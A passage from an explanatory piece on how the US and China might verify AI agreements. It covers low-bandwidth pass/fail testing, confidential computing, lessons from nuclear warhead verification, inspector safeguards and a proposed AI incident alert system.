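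The amount of information that leaves the guarded room can be tiny. A "pass" or "fail" is one bit, while a terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits. If each visit produced 1,000 such results, copying the weights through them would take eight billion visits. The tests can stay secret too. Chips with Confidential Computing, the feature behind AISI's pilot, aim to protect the weights and tests through encryption instead of a guarded room, but both countries must trust the chip.

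In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts tried something similar for nuclear weapons. They worked on instruments that would measure the radiation from a closed container and show only a green or red light, so that an inspector could confirm that the container held weapons plutonium without learning the warhead's design. The engineering went fairly well, but the governments never put the system into use.

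Other remedies limit what an inspector can see. Kimpson's probe, for instance, measures current and has no access to the model or its data. Host officials can accompany foreign inspectors, as they have done for decades in nuclear arms control. Both countries can examine the design of every sensor, take a random sample apart to look for hidden transmitters, and keep the rest disconnected from the internet.

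These measures protect a developer's secrets better than a government's. A fail on a test of biological weapons knowledge is only one bit, but a rival would learn from it that the model has that knowledge. A country might also refuse to let foreigners near data centres that do military work. If an agreement exempted those sites, its parties would have to accept that they could not verify the third claim there.

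*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both can trust. That seems essential, since neither would install a sensor that the other had designed alone. The paper describes methods of varying maturity and concludes that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major American AI developers asked their government to support tools that would help control the pace of AI development.

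Governments have discussed much more modest measures. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries set up an AI incident alert system. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. An alert system is a sensible place to start because it needs no inspectors and exposes few secrets. But it would give neither country a way to learn of an incident that the other chose not to report.
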